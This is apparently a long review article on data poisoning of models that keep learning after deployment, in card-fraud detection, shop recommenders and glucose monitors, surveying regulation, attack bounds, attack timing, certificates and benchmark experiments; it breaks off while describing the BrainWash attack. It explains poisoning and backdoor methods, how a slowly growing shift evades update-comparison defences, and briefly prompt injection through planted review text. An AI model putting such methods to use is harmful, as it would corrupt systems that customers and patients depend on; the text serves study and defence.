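# Data poisoning of continuous-learning systems in finance, retail and medical devices

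## How systems that keep learning work, and what it means to poison them

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone deliberately adds, alters or removes a machine-learning model's training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. A model is a program that turns an input, such as a card payment, into an output, such as a fraud score. Many commercial systems use continuous learning, which means that the model keeps training on new data after it is put to use, instead of finishing its training first. Banks, online shops and some makers of medical software update their models this way. Customers, sellers, patients and strangers supply some of the new data, so any of them can influence what the model learns.

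### Locked and learning algorithms

A locked algorithm, the opposite of a continuous-learning model, gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. In medicine the term goes back to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medical devices may go on sale. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper of April 2019, contrasted locked algorithms with adaptive ones, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process. It divided adaptation into two stages: learning, for example when new cases are added to the training database, and updating, when the new version goes into service. The same scan may therefore get a different reading after an update. The machine-learning software the FDA had allowed onto the market by 2019 was typically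 locked.

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) described the "update problem": whether a regulator that has found a product safe and effective should authorise only the version it examined or let the product go on learning. A strict lock gives up much of the benefit of software that can evolve. They did not think a lock was safe either, and argued in the manuscript that the locked/adaptive distinction misses the central risks. One of these is concept drift, a change over time, without any tampering, in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. A locked model keeps applying its old rules after that relation has changed. They advised regulators to monitor systems continuously and rely less on advance plans for future changes. The FDA nonetheless allows such plans. Once it approves a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a maker may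 make the changes listed there without a new application.

In the *Harvard Business Review* article *When machine learning goes off the rails*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2021) extended the question from medicine to business in general. They asked whether firms should let their products evolve on their own or lock the algorithms and update them periodically, and how often any such updates should happen. An apparently condensed version in the newspaper BusinessDay gives the example of a stock-trading algorithm that may do badly in a recession because its training data covers only calm markets and strong growth. It also lists questions for executives to ask before they choose, including how much an unlocked system would improve from new data and which outside data sources the system's behaviour depends on. Dependence on outside data is also a security concern. A contributor to AI Business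 (2019) had already warned that continuous learning exposes firms to attackers who tamper with training data.

The distinction between locked and continuously learning models matters less to an attacker than to a regulator. A maker who retrains a locked model every quarter on records from the field is also practising continuous learning, with a pause before each release. The FDA placed products on a spectrum from locked to continuously learning. To poison a model, an attacker needs to influence data that will be used to train its next version. Locking adds steps between that data and the next release, which gives the maker a chance to inspect the data.

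### Three ways of updating

How long a poisoned record matters depends on how the system updates. Write θ for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

A model that updates after every example makes a prediction, receives the correct answer (the label), and moves its parameters a small step in the direction that would have reduced the error:

θ′ = θ − η · g(θ, x, y)

Here x is the input, y the label, g the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Incoming data goes straight to the model unless the operator filters it first. An attacker may be able to see the effect of one record before sending the next. Later clean examples tend to reduce the damage, provided enough of them arrive and they cover the same cases.

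With scheduled retraining, a firm keeps a window of recent data, say the last 90 days, and at fixed times fits a fresh model to all of it, choosing the θ that minimizes total error. If the firm retrains weekly, a poisoned record is used to train twelve or thirteen successive versions before it drops out of the window. In each version, its effect is weighed against that of every clean record in the window, and the firm can test the candidate model before release. Of the three arrangements, this one gives a careful operator the most chances to notice a problem, but it is slow to react to genuine changes in the data.

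In the remaining method, the operator starts from the current θ and continues training on only the newest records, called an update batch, perhaps because storage is expensive or privacy rules forbid keeping patient files. Research papers on models trained on a sequence of datasets call this continual learning and call each batch a task. Because a new batch doesn't refresh what the model learned from earlier ones, the model can lose earlier skills, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is to mix old examples from a store, called a replay memory, into each update. Training without old data helps a poisoner because no old examples dilute the poison. A replay memory can also help the poisoner, because a poisoned example stored there can come back in later updates.

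When an update turns out to be bad, the operator can try a rollback, which restores a version of the model saved before that update. This is fairly simple if the model is updated weekly and each version is saved. If the model changes after every example, the operator must have saved copies along the way and must work out when the poisoning began. The rollback also discards whatever the model has learned from legitimate data since the restored copy was saved.

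### From an outsider's hands to the model

In a typical system for detecting card fraud, the payer chooses or influences the amount, time, shop, device and delivery address of a payment. The merchant's terminal or website adds other fields, and the record travels through the card network to the bank that issued the card, where a model scores it and the bank approves or declines the payment. The record has no label yet. It gets one days or weeks later, when the cardholder disputes the charge, an investigator marks it as fraud, or the bank counts it as legitimate because nobody has complained. Bank staff or a contractor's software then joins the label to the record and stores the pair for the model's next update.

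A criminal who holds cards in their own name can control both parts of a training example, the purchase data and its label. They make unusual purchases and never dispute them, so the bank records the purchases as legitimate. A merchant working with the criminal can also write to the record, and an insider with access to the stored table can do so without any purchases.

A shop's recommender is easier to poison. Ranking models commonly treat a click as evidence of interest, so whoever generates a click also generates a training label. Anyone who can open the page can add clicks, though reviews may require an account or a purchase. Sellers write the titles, descriptions and prices. The platform then tries to filter out bots and fake reviews, and software condenses the remaining events into ranking signals such as the click-through rate or the average rating. Platform staff and their suppliers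 can alter the data at this stage. After the update, the new ranking determines which products the next visitors see, and therefore which clicks can enter the following update.

Far fewer people can change the data that a patient's device learns from. Some continuous glucose monitors, which estimate blood sugar from a sensor under the skin, let the patient correct them with a fingertip blood test. The patient enters the result, and the device adjusts the formula that converts the sensor's signal s into a glucose level. In the simplest case, the formula is a straight line, a·s + b. This calibration is a small form of learning, with two parameters and a handful of examples, so a single false value can shift every later reading. The patient or a carer can enter that value, and so could an intruder who controls the phone app or the wireless link. If the maker also pools readings to train its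 next release, clinic staff, server administrators and data suppliers can change the training data too, though one patient's readings have very little effect on that release.

Firms arrange these steps in different ways, and what an attacker needs to plant a false training example differs greatly between the sectors. A false click takes almost no effort, a false example based on a payment requires making a real purchase and waiting some weeks, and a false calibration example requires access to one particular person's equipment.

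### What counts as poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes poisoning from related attacks mainly by timing. Poisoning interferes with training, while evasion uses a crafted input to deceive the finished model without changing it. For instance, people who attacked one commercial detector of phishing pages used methods no more elaborate than cropping, masking and blurring images.

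In a system that keeps learning, an attack that evades detection can also corrupt later training data. If a fraudulent payment gets past the detector and the cardholder does not notice it, it enters the next update labeled "legitimate". This is poisoning only if the thief intended to change the model, but the mislabeled payment has the same effect on the model if the thief only wanted the money.

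Prompt injection is a different attack, aimed at language models. A language model receives its developer's instructions and outside text in a single stream, so an attacker can plant an instruction in the outside text, such as a product review that a shopping assistant will process. The model may then follow that instruction. The attack does not change the model's parameters, and removing the text removes the problem, unless the operator later trains on the logged conversation.

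Neither honest errors nor concept drift requires an attacker. A nurse may mistype a reading, or a customer may dispute a payment that a spouse made. *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes an example of drift in which abrupt changes in what people bought during the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted online retailers' algorithms and affected models for inventory management and fraud detection. A monitoring program can detect that the data has changed, but the data alone doesn't show whether someone changed it deliberately.

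Drift also gives attackers an opening, because firms retrain in response to it. Vassilev and colleagues describe this for software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain such detectors on data from the running plant because its normal signals shift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the operator is collecting that data, and the retrained detector then treats a real attack as normal operation. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning in general difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training. Yet in the real cases they list, the attackers sent their samples after the model's release and relied on continuous updating to incorporate them.

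Research on poisoning systems that keep learning has been slow to develop. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks, still listed continual learning as a direction for future work. Many of the standard categories of poisoning therefore come from experiments in which the target model is trained only once.

### What attackers want, can change and know

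A threat model is a statement of those three things, and the result of any poisoning experiment holds only under its threat model.

An availability attack makes the model worse in general. Vassilev and colleagues recount an early example from 2008, in which researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary mail, and a filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages. This kind of damage usually shows up in standard accuracy measures, if someone is watching them. A targeted attack changes the output only for chosen cases, such as one seller's products, one applicant's loan, or a whole group of people who share certain features, while everything else looks normal.

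A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In the first such attack, BadNets (2017), researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. For a fraud detector, the trigger might be an unusual combination of amount and merchant type. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor requires control over both the training data and the inputs after training. A bank's customer has both, because the model later trains on the payments it scores.

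Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker alters: the labels, the inputs, or both, which includes inventing records. Label flipping, the crudest form, gives existing examples wrong labels, and an availability attack of this kind may need to mislabel a large share of the training set. Clean-label poison uses correctly labelled examples, so checking the labels does not reveal it. It suits cases where someone else does the labelling, as when an attacker submits files to a security service and antivirus programs classify them. The undisputed odd purchases described earlier are of this type. Attackers can also remove data. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* counts erasing part of a dataset as a form of manipulation, and a seller who gets honest bad reviews taken down changes what a ranking model learns.

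Some attackers can tamper with the model update itself instead of the data, which is called model poisoning. The usual setting is federated learning, in which hospitals or phones each train on their own records and send only the resulting parameter changes to a central server. One compromised participant can send a doctored change. Vassilev and colleagues add that most backdoors planted this way fade unless the compromised participants take part regularly, so further updating can also remove poison.

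An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings, to black-box, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and researchers use them to find the worst case. Gray-box attacks assume partial knowledge. For example, the attacker might know which features a bank extracts from a payment but not the model that uses them. A common gray-box method is to train a substitute for the victim's model, called a surrogate, craft poison that works on it, and hope it also works on the original. A successful white-box attack shows that a model can be corrupted, but not that a customer could do it, although continuous learning gives the customer more than one try.

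### Privacy, intellectual property and safety

Privacy harm is the exposure of information about the people in the training data. One form is membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular record was in that data. If the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. In finance, an insider at a lender could plant records that make the credit model's scores reveal whether a named person had defaulted on one of its loans.

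Harm to intellectual property affects the model's owner, who loses control of valuable assets such as the model's parameters, its design or the proprietary data it learned from. A competitor might poison a retailer's pricing model so that they can work out its pricing formula from the published prices.

Vassilev and colleagues class both kinds of leak as "privacy compromise", which is awkward for a business because one harms customers and the other harms shareholders. For predictive models, they attribute leaks to attackers who query a finished system, and they list poisoning only under availability and integrity, which covers targeted attacks and backdoors. For generative models, they also list backdoor poisoning under privacy. ITPro reports an example in which researchers from Google and three universities got a language model to disclose sensitive data by planting poisoned samples in its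 training set.

Safety harm is physical injury or an increased risk of it. For example, a false calibration value could make a glucose monitor read too high, causing an automatic pump to give the patient too much insulin.

Different kinds of evidence on how far such attacks can go are useful for different questions. Mathematical proofs set bounds on how far a given amount of poison can move a learner, under assumptions that real systems only partly meet. Benchmark experiments measure attacks on public datasets. Simulated attacks on finance, retail and medical models are closer to practice, as are experiments on leaks of data and models, but in all of these the experimenter decides what access the attacker has. Documented incidents involve real attackers and systems, but victims may never notice or report an attack. Surveys and regulators' records help show how exposed systems are, including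 how many medical devices are allowed to change after approval. Trials of defences measure how much poison still gets through and how much the defence reduces accuracy.

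## What mathematics says about how far poisoned data can move a learner

An anomaly detector flags inputs unlike earlier ones. A very simple kind treats each input as a point in space, keeps a running average c of past points, and accepts a new point x if it lies within a fixed distance r of c. A bank might describe each payment by its amount, its hour and its distance from the cardholder's home, and hold back any payment that falls outside the ball of radius r around c. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how many poisoned points an attacker needs to move the ball to a chosen place. Kloft and Laskov had web traffic in mind, but the geometry doesn't depend on what the points represent.

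### The price of moving a running average

The attacker wants the detector to accept some point A outside the ball, such as a large transfer at night. They know the current centre c and radius, and can send new points but cannot alter stored ones. The detector learns only from points it accepts, so a point outside the ball has no effect. The best poisoned point is on the edge of the ball, on the line from c to A. A point closer to c would move the centre less, and a point off the line would move it partly in a direction that doesn't help the attacker.

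Suppose first that each new point has the fixed weight 1/n, where n is the number of points in the detector's window:

c′ = c + (1/n)(x − c)

At the edge, x − c has length r, so each poisoned point moves the centre by r/n. The ball moves with the centre, which lets the attacker place the next point slightly further out and gain the same distance again. After k points the centre has moved kr/n. To move it a distance D, the attacker therefore needs

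k = nD/r

Now suppose the detector forgets nothing. The average covers one more point each time, so the first poisoned point has weight 1/(n+1), the second 1/(n+2), and so on. The total shift is r times the sum of these weights, which is about r·ln(1 + k/n). Solving for k gives

k ≈ n(e^(D/r) − 1)

For a detector that starts with n = 1,000 clean points, the two formulas give these numbers of poisoned points:

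| Shift of the centre | Fixed weight 1/n | Nothing forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 180 | about 197 |
| 2r | 2,000 | about 6,389 |
| 5r | 5,000 | about 147,400 |

Nelson and Joseph showed in 2006 that when a detector never forgets old data, the number of poisoned points an attacker needs grows exponentially with how far they want to move it. This seems to help the defender, but Kloft and Laskov objected that an endless memory defeats the purpose of continuous learning. After a million payments, the next one has a weight of about a millionth, whether a thief or an honest customer sent it, so the detector can no longer follow concept drift.

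The protection is also weak when the attacker doesn't need to move the ball far. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 types of attack on web servers and found that they lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the ball. At that distance, as the first row shows, endless memory increases the number of poisoned points the attacker needs by less than a tenth.

When a detector has a limited window, the rule for choosing which old point to drop is a possible defence against poisoning. Dropping the oldest point or a random one leaves the attacker's effort essentially unchanged. Dropping the stored point nearest to the new arrival preserves variety in the window, but in simulations the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned points, and moved faster when the data had more dimensions. Against a detector of this type with 250 training points from real web traffic, no attack had to overwrite more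 than 35% of that number.

### What changes when the attacker supplies only a share

So far every new point has come from the attacker. Let ν be the share of new points that the attacker supplies, with honest points making up the rest. A poisoned point still pushes the centre outward by r/n. Honest points scatter around the original centre, so once the centre has moved a distance D, each of them pulls it back by D/n on average. The push and the pull balance when νr = (1 − ν)D, which means that the average shift never exceeds

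D = r · ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the new data can move the centre by at most about 0.053r, however long the attack continues. A shift of 2r requires two thirds of all new data, and a shift of 5r requires five sixths. The maximum shift does not depend on the window size n, so a longer window only delays the attacker.

This calculation assumes that the detector learns from every honest point. But as the ball moves, the detector rejects honest points that fall outside it, and these stop pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore added an alarm: if the detector rejects more than a share α of honest points, the operator restores a safe version and switches off learning for a while. The ceiling then becomes r(ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)). With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, that is about 0.058r, not much worse than before.

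In the web-traffic data, the formula implied that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. In a simulation, an attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2% failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. This closely matches the prediction, but the simulation drew its honest traffic from a fixed collection, so it shared the proof's assumption that honest behaviour does not drift.

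Whether the ceiling protects a business depends on whose data enters the average. A criminal ring would struggle to supply 5% of a large bank's payments. But if the bank keeps a separate average for each cardholder, a criminal with a card in their own name supplies all the data for that average. The ceiling then disappears, and the number of poisoned points needed falls back to nD/r. The same is true of a patient's glucose monitor if an intruder controls its calibration.

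### When poison looks like honest change

A running average has no labels and only one thing to learn. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied models with many parameters that train on one update batch after another without keeping the old data. In their update rule, the new parameters θₜ are the θ that minimizes

Lₜ(θ) + ½(θ − θₜ₋₁)ᵀHₜ(θ − θₜ₋₁)

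Here Lₜ is the average error on batch t, and the second term is a penalty for moving away from the old parameters θₜ₋₁. The operator chooses the matrix Hₜ, which sets how strongly the penalty applies to each direction of change. Such regularization-based methods are a standard remedy for catastrophic forgetting. The model fits the newest batch freely if the penalty is zero and stops changing if it is infinite.

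Hu and Duan classified attacks by frequency, size and pattern. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned batches, K, grows in proportion to the total number of batches, T, and infrequent if K stays below some fixed number however large T gets. Size is the average squared disturbance, M, that the attacker may add to a batch, and it is unbounded if M grows at least as fast as T. The pattern is shifted if the poison pushes the data in some direction on average, and non-shifted if the poison averages to zero and only adds noise.

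The defender succeeds if the model's excess risk, the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best possible model, falls to zero as batches accumulate. The results were these:

| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | Convergence, with task-to-task verification |
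| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Convergence, faster with a suitable penalty |

The proof for the first row needs only one parameter. Let each batch be a single number yₜ that equals the true value θ* plus some honest noise. The update rule then reduces to a weighted average,

θₜ = cₜθₜ₋₁ + (1 − cₜ)yₜ

where cₜ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the penalty. The attacker adds the same amount Δ to every batch. If mₜ is the model's average error after batch t, then

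mₜ − Δ = cₜ(mₜ₋₁ − Δ)

Each update multiplies the gap between the model's error and Δ by cₜ. If the penalties are weak enough for the model's starting error to vanish over time, the gap shrinks to zero, so the model converges to θ* + Δ. If the penalties are strong enough to prevent this, the model keeps part of its starting error even without an attack.

Changing the penalty cannot help, because a stream with a true value of 100 and 10 added by poisoning is identical to an honest stream with a true value of 110. A shop that sees a product's daily clicks rise from 100 to 110 needs information from outside the stream to tell whether the rise is genuine, such as whether the extra visitors bought anything.

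The damage in the example is still limited, because the model's final error equals Δ. A small push therefore causes a small error, which a firm may be able to tolerate. The proof also assumes the attacker can poison every batch, the most extreme version of a frequent attack. If the attacker poisons a random share q of the batches and the operator fixes the penalties in advance, the same recursion gives a final bias of qΔ.

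The second row concerns noise that keeps growing. Averaging T equally noisy batches divides the variance by T at best, so if the attacker can make the variance grow in proportion to T, the noise never averages out. Few business systems would allow this, since a payment field or a blood sugar reading has a plausible range and software can reject values beyond it. The steady push in the first row is a more realistic worry because it can pass every range check.

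The last row covers bounded noise without a shift, which averages out by itself, but slowly. Hu and Duan sped this up through their choice of Hₜ. They chose it assuming that every batch might be poisoned, and gave extra protection to the directions in which a small disturbance of the data moves the model most. They proved the speed-up only for a special case where those directions stay the same over time.

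### Comparing one update with the next

An obvious defence against rare attacks is to reject any batch that moves the model unusually far. However, a large move can come from either a poisoned batch or an honest batch that is correcting the effects of earlier poison. Rejecting the honest batch would leave those effects in place.

Hu and Duan's answer, task-to-task verification, compares the last two moves in a way that cancels the influence of the older model. With one parameter and a constant weight c, the algebra takes one line:

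(θₜ − θₜ₋₁) − c(θₜ₋₁ − θₜ₋₂) = (1 − c)(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

Everything before the last two batches has dropped out, leaving only the difference between them. With many parameters, matrices computed from the curvature of the error function take the place of c, exactly for linear models and approximately for others. The system uses the length of the result as its detection score. If the score is much larger than its recent average, the system rolls back both of the latest updates and returns to θₜ₋₂, because the score can't be used to tell which batch was bad. The operator may therefore lose an honest batch.

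With this defence and a suitable penalty, the excess risk is at most a constant times K²/T. If an attacker poisons twice as many batches, the operator must collect four times as many to keep the same guarantee. The theorem covers linear regression where the true relation is the same in every batch and the attacker alters only the labels.

The experiments went beyond those conditions. Hu and Duan split two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, into 100 batches each and poisoned 10 of them at random. The score flagged every attack in both. On CIFAR-100, the model's accuracy barely changed when the attacks arrived, so an operator watching only accuracy would have missed them.

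The one-parameter formula also shows how an attacker can evade the method. If the attacker adds the same Δ to two batches in a row, the difference yₜ − yₜ₋₁ doesn't change. A continuous campaign can therefore show up only when it starts or stops, and an attacker who increases Δ slowly may avoid even that. An abrupt honest change, such as the change in shopping at the start of the pandemic, would raise the score as an attack does. The method works better against an occasional attacker, such as an intruder who briefly has access to a hospital's database, than against a seller who generates fake clicks every day.

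The negative results have limited reach. The theorem shows only that no penalty works in some problem instances, so it may not apply to a given fraud detector or recommender. The theory also assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's current state and the current batch. Few outsiders could know both, although a steady push Δ requires neither. Finally, the theory does not cover replay memories. In the photograph experiments, a method with a replay memory resisted the rare attacks better than a method with only a penalty, because its clean stored examples limited how far the model moved, but it did much worse under frequent noise.

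### Choosing when to poison

In these proofs the attacker mostly repeats one move, but a real attacker might save their effort for the moments when it counts most. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) treats the choice of which examples to alter, and how, as an optimization problem. The attacker knows the entire stream in advance, including its order, and may alter at most K examples, keeping each within a permitted range. The learner takes one gradient step per example. Changing an early example affects every later version of the model, so the attacker works backwards through the updates to calculate how much each possible change would contribute to the attack.

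Wang and Chaudhuri considered two aims an attacker might have. The first concerns only the model at the end of the stream, which would fit a medical device whose maker trains on field data and then releases a locked version. The second concerns the model's errors throughout the stream, as in their example of a tool that predicts changes in stock prices.

They tested both on streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including a collection of spam. The best timing depended on the aim. Attacks meant to spoil the final model concentrated on the end of the stream, provided the learning rate stayed constant or fell slowly. Attacks meant to cause errors throughout mostly concentrated on the beginning, so that the damage had time to accumulate. Attackers who planned around the order of the data did more harm than those who ignored it or only flipped labels.

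Learners whose learning rate fell quickly were the most vulnerable, and the attacks on them came at the start of the data stream, whatever the attacker's aim. Wang and Chaudhuri explained that such a model depends heavily on its first few examples. This makes the result for the detector that forgets nothing less reassuring, because its step size also keeps falling. An attacker needs exponentially many poisoned points to move that detector far, but only because the first n points were clean. An operator who relies on a long memory therefore has to be particularly sure that the earliest data are clean.

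Most attackers cannot realistically know the whole data stream in advance. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) therefore treated the attack as a control problem, in which the attacker acts at each step without knowing what data will come later. The state is the current model together with the next data point, which the attacker can replace with another. Each step carries a penalty that combines the model's distance from the attacker's target with the size of the change to the data. The attacker tries to minimize the total penalty over time, with later penalties counting slightly less.

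The attacker cannot see future data, so they estimate it from the data so far. At each step they plan a sequence of changes, carry out only the first, observe the result and plan again. Engineers use the same procedure, called model predictive control, in cars and chemical plants.

In a toy experiment, an attacker that planned ahead did far better than a greedy one. The learner had to find the centres of two clusters of numbers, at −1 and +1, starting from estimates of −2 and +2. The attacker wanted to push the estimates the other way, to −3 and +3, and tried to minimize its own loss. Over 500 steps, that loss was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 for the greedy attacker, who minimized the loss of each step separately. The planner reduced it to 1,265, close to the 1,256 of an attacker who knew all the future data. The planner altered the early points heavily, accepting a high loss at first,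 and later needed only small changes to hold the model in place. On ten real datasets, the greedy attacker again did little better than no attack, while a planner that could look far enough ahead matched the attacker who knew the future data.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the attacker loses by having to estimate the data. If ε measures the error of the estimate, C is the highest possible cost of a step and γ is the factor that discounts later costs, the loss is at most γCε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, the limit is 9,900Cε. The total cost of any attack is at most 100C, so the limit is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that the attacker's ignorance of future data hardly protects the learner.

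This attacker is still far stronger than a bank's customer, because they can alter every data point before it reaches the learner, including other people's, and can see the model after each update. Zhang and colleagues argued that online shops are particularly exposed because manipulating user data is relatively easy there, but a seller with fake accounts can add data points and can't change those of honest shoppers. Wang and Chaudhuri left attacks on systems that learn by trial and error which option works best as an open question.

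### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

A certificate is a proven upper limit on the harm that any attacker of a given strength can do. Most earlier certificates assume that the attacker poisons a dataset once, before training starts. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) proposed what they believe is the first general method for computing certificates against attackers who watch the model and react. In their setup, at each step, with a fixed probability ε, the attacker replaces the incoming point with any point from a permitted set, and can base the choice on everything the model has done so far.

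The certificate limits the average of some loss ℓ(θ) over the long run. It rests on an auxiliary function λ, which assigns a number to every possible setting of the parameters. Let B be the largest value that

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

can take for any parameters θ and any permitted poison, where θ′ is the model after the update and E means the average over chance. At every step, then, the loss is at most B plus the expected fall in λ. Adding up many steps cancels all the values of λ except the first and the last, and dividing by the number of steps makes those two negligible as long as λ stays bounded. The long-run average loss therefore cannot exceed B. No assumption about the attacker's strategy enters, since B already allows for the worst poison at every possible state of the model.

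Any λ gives a valid limit, but a badly chosen one gives a limit too high to be useful, so the practical task is to find a good λ. Bose and colleagues did this with quadratic functions, both for estimating an average and for classifying with a linear model.

Their version of the running average requires the poisoned points to lie within a fixed distance R of the true average, whereas Kloft and Laskov's requires them to lie within a fixed distance r of the learner's current estimate. The same balance of push and pull as before shows that an attacker with a share ε of the data can shift the estimate by at most εR on average. For an attacker with 5% of the data, the two versions hardly differ. With two thirds of the data, the attacker can shift the estimate by 2r in Kloft and Laskov's version but by only two thirds of R in this one, and even an attacker who controls all the data cannot shift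 it by more than R. A bank could thus limit the damage to a cardholder's profile by checking payments against a reference that does not learn, but honest customers whose habits change a lot would keep exceeding the old limit.

For classification, Bose and colleagues used pairs of image classes and poisoned 1% to 5% of the data. They tried three attacks, two of which used the model's current parameters to find harmful points. The measured loss always stayed below the certificate, and the true worst case lies between the two. They also used the certificates to choose the learner's settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of the penalty on large parameters, looking for values that worked well on related datasets both with and without an attacker. In another test, on a model that scores how helpful a chatbot's answers are, badly chosen settings left the learner much more open to attack.

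The guarantee covers a narrower situation than most deployed systems face. It assumes that the distribution of honest data stays the same, so it does not cover concept drift. It also applies to an average over time, which can stay low even if the model is badly wrong during the few hours when a thief exploits it. Bose and colleagues left to future work deep learning, which many commercial models depend on.

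## Benchmark experiments on models trained on one batch after another

Few of the proofs cover deep networks, the many-layered models behind most image and language software. Researchers have learned about poisoning these networks mainly through experiments. They typically split a collection of labelled photographs into update batches, train a network on one batch after another, and poison some of the data. Other researchers can repeat the test because the photographs and training methods are public.

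### One distorted batch

CIFAR-10, which Hu and Duan also used, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including cats, dogs and cars. In a common experiment, a network trains on five batches of 10,000 photographs, one after another, each with two new classes. It must then sort new photographs into all ten classes without being told which batch each photograph's class came from.

In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm an attacker can do with access to only one of these batches. The attacker sees neither the model nor the other batches, so they cannot calculate which changes would do the most damage. Instead, they apply an ordinary distortion, such as blur or noise, and leave the labels correct (clean-label poisoning). They distort either the whole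 batch or, in a version Pawlak and colleagues call "bait", only half of its classes. The work also appears in conference proceedings as Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2026).

The network learned with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a method that needs no stored photographs. LwF takes the old model's outputs for the new photographs and makes the updated model keep giving similar outputs for the old classes while it learns the new ones. For comparison, Pawlak and colleagues also trained a network jointly, on all five batches at once, with the same poison. The preprint gives these final accuracies, in per cent, on undistorted test photographs after an attacker blurred the third batch:

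| Training | Blurred classes | Earlier classes | Poisoned batch | Later classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | None | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| Joint | Both | 94.1 | 0.1 | 93.1 |
| Joint | One of two | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 |
| Sequential | None | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 |
| Sequential | Both | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 |
| Sequential | One of two | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 |

When the model was trained on one batch after another, blurring one class of the third batch cut final accuracy from 62.3% to 43.8% on classes from earlier batches and from 63.9% to 50.2% on classes from later ones. The same poisoning under joint training severely reduced accuracy on part of the third batch but barely changed it on the other eight classes.

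The difference comes from the other photographs the network trains on alongside the poisoned ones. When a batch contains one blurred class and one sharp class, the easiest way to tell them apart is by the blur, so the network can learn to treat sharpness as a sign of the second class. The test photographs are all sharp. After the attack, the network almost never predicted the blurred class, and it assigned many photographs of other classes to the sharp one. This shortcut fails immediately in joint training because the photographs of the other eight classes are sharp too, but in sequential training the batch doesn't include those photographs, so the mistake goes uncorrected. LwF's reminders of the old classes may not help much either, since they are based on the same partly blurred batch. Plots of the network's outputs showed that the classes had shifted slightly rather than collapsed into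 one another, and the shift carried over into later batches.

The size of the effect varied with the setup, and the CIFAR-10 result is among the larger ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the bait attack lowered overall accuracy from 48.8% to 39.9%, about as much as distorting the whole batch did. On a harder dataset with 20 classes in the poisoned batch, distorting the whole batch did more harm than the bait. A second training method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier batches. The model trained with EWC forgot so much even without an attack that the bait lowered its overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 18.2% to 14.8%, where random guessing would give 10%.

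Pawlak and colleagues also found that the attacker must distort about 90% or more of the photographs in each attacked class. At 80% the effect was much weaker, presumably because enough clean examples remained to make the shortcut unreliable. The mildest distortions had almost no effect, and using several kinds of distortion at once did less damage than using one.

A replay memory, which let the network mix 2,000 stored photographs into its updates, helped a great deal. With it, accuracy on earlier classes was 73.8% with the bait and 73.9% without an attack, and the damage was limited to the poisoned batch. But this memory was certain to be clean, because the attacker could poison only one batch. Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that a real operator can't be sure of this.

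Making LwF protect old knowledge more strongly mostly shifted the damage from later classes to earlier ones. Raising the protection setting from 1 to 10 reduced the loss on later classes from 12.6 to 7.4 percentage points but increased the loss on earlier classes from 3.1 to 7.1.

An operator could easily miss the attack. Test photographs set aside from the new batch are distorted too, so the updated model's accuracy on them looks reasonable. The operator has no old photographs to test on and does not know in advance how accurate the model should be on new classes. Pawlak and colleagues propose a detector that compares the network before and after each update.

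The attacker needs to control almost every example of a class, which most customers of a large firm would be unable to do. The attack is more realistic against a firm that buys its training data from several suppliers and trains on each delivery separately. Because the attack takes no skill, a fault can have the same effect. For example, a supplier that used a badly focused camera for only some of the products could poison the data by accident.

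### Attacks that exploit the model or its memory

Most earlier attacks assumed that the attacker had more access. Of the six that Pawlak and colleagues list, four require access to the model, and only two work with access to a single batch.

One of those two is BrainWash, a method for making a network forget. The attacker knows the network's current parameters and can alter the next batch, but has none of the old data and does not know which method the victim uses to prevent forgetting. In Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, the attack has two steps. The attacker first reconstructs rough substitutes for the old photographs by adjusting images until the network confidently assigns them to the old classes. Then they look for the noise δ that, once added to the new batch, does most damage to the old knowledge:

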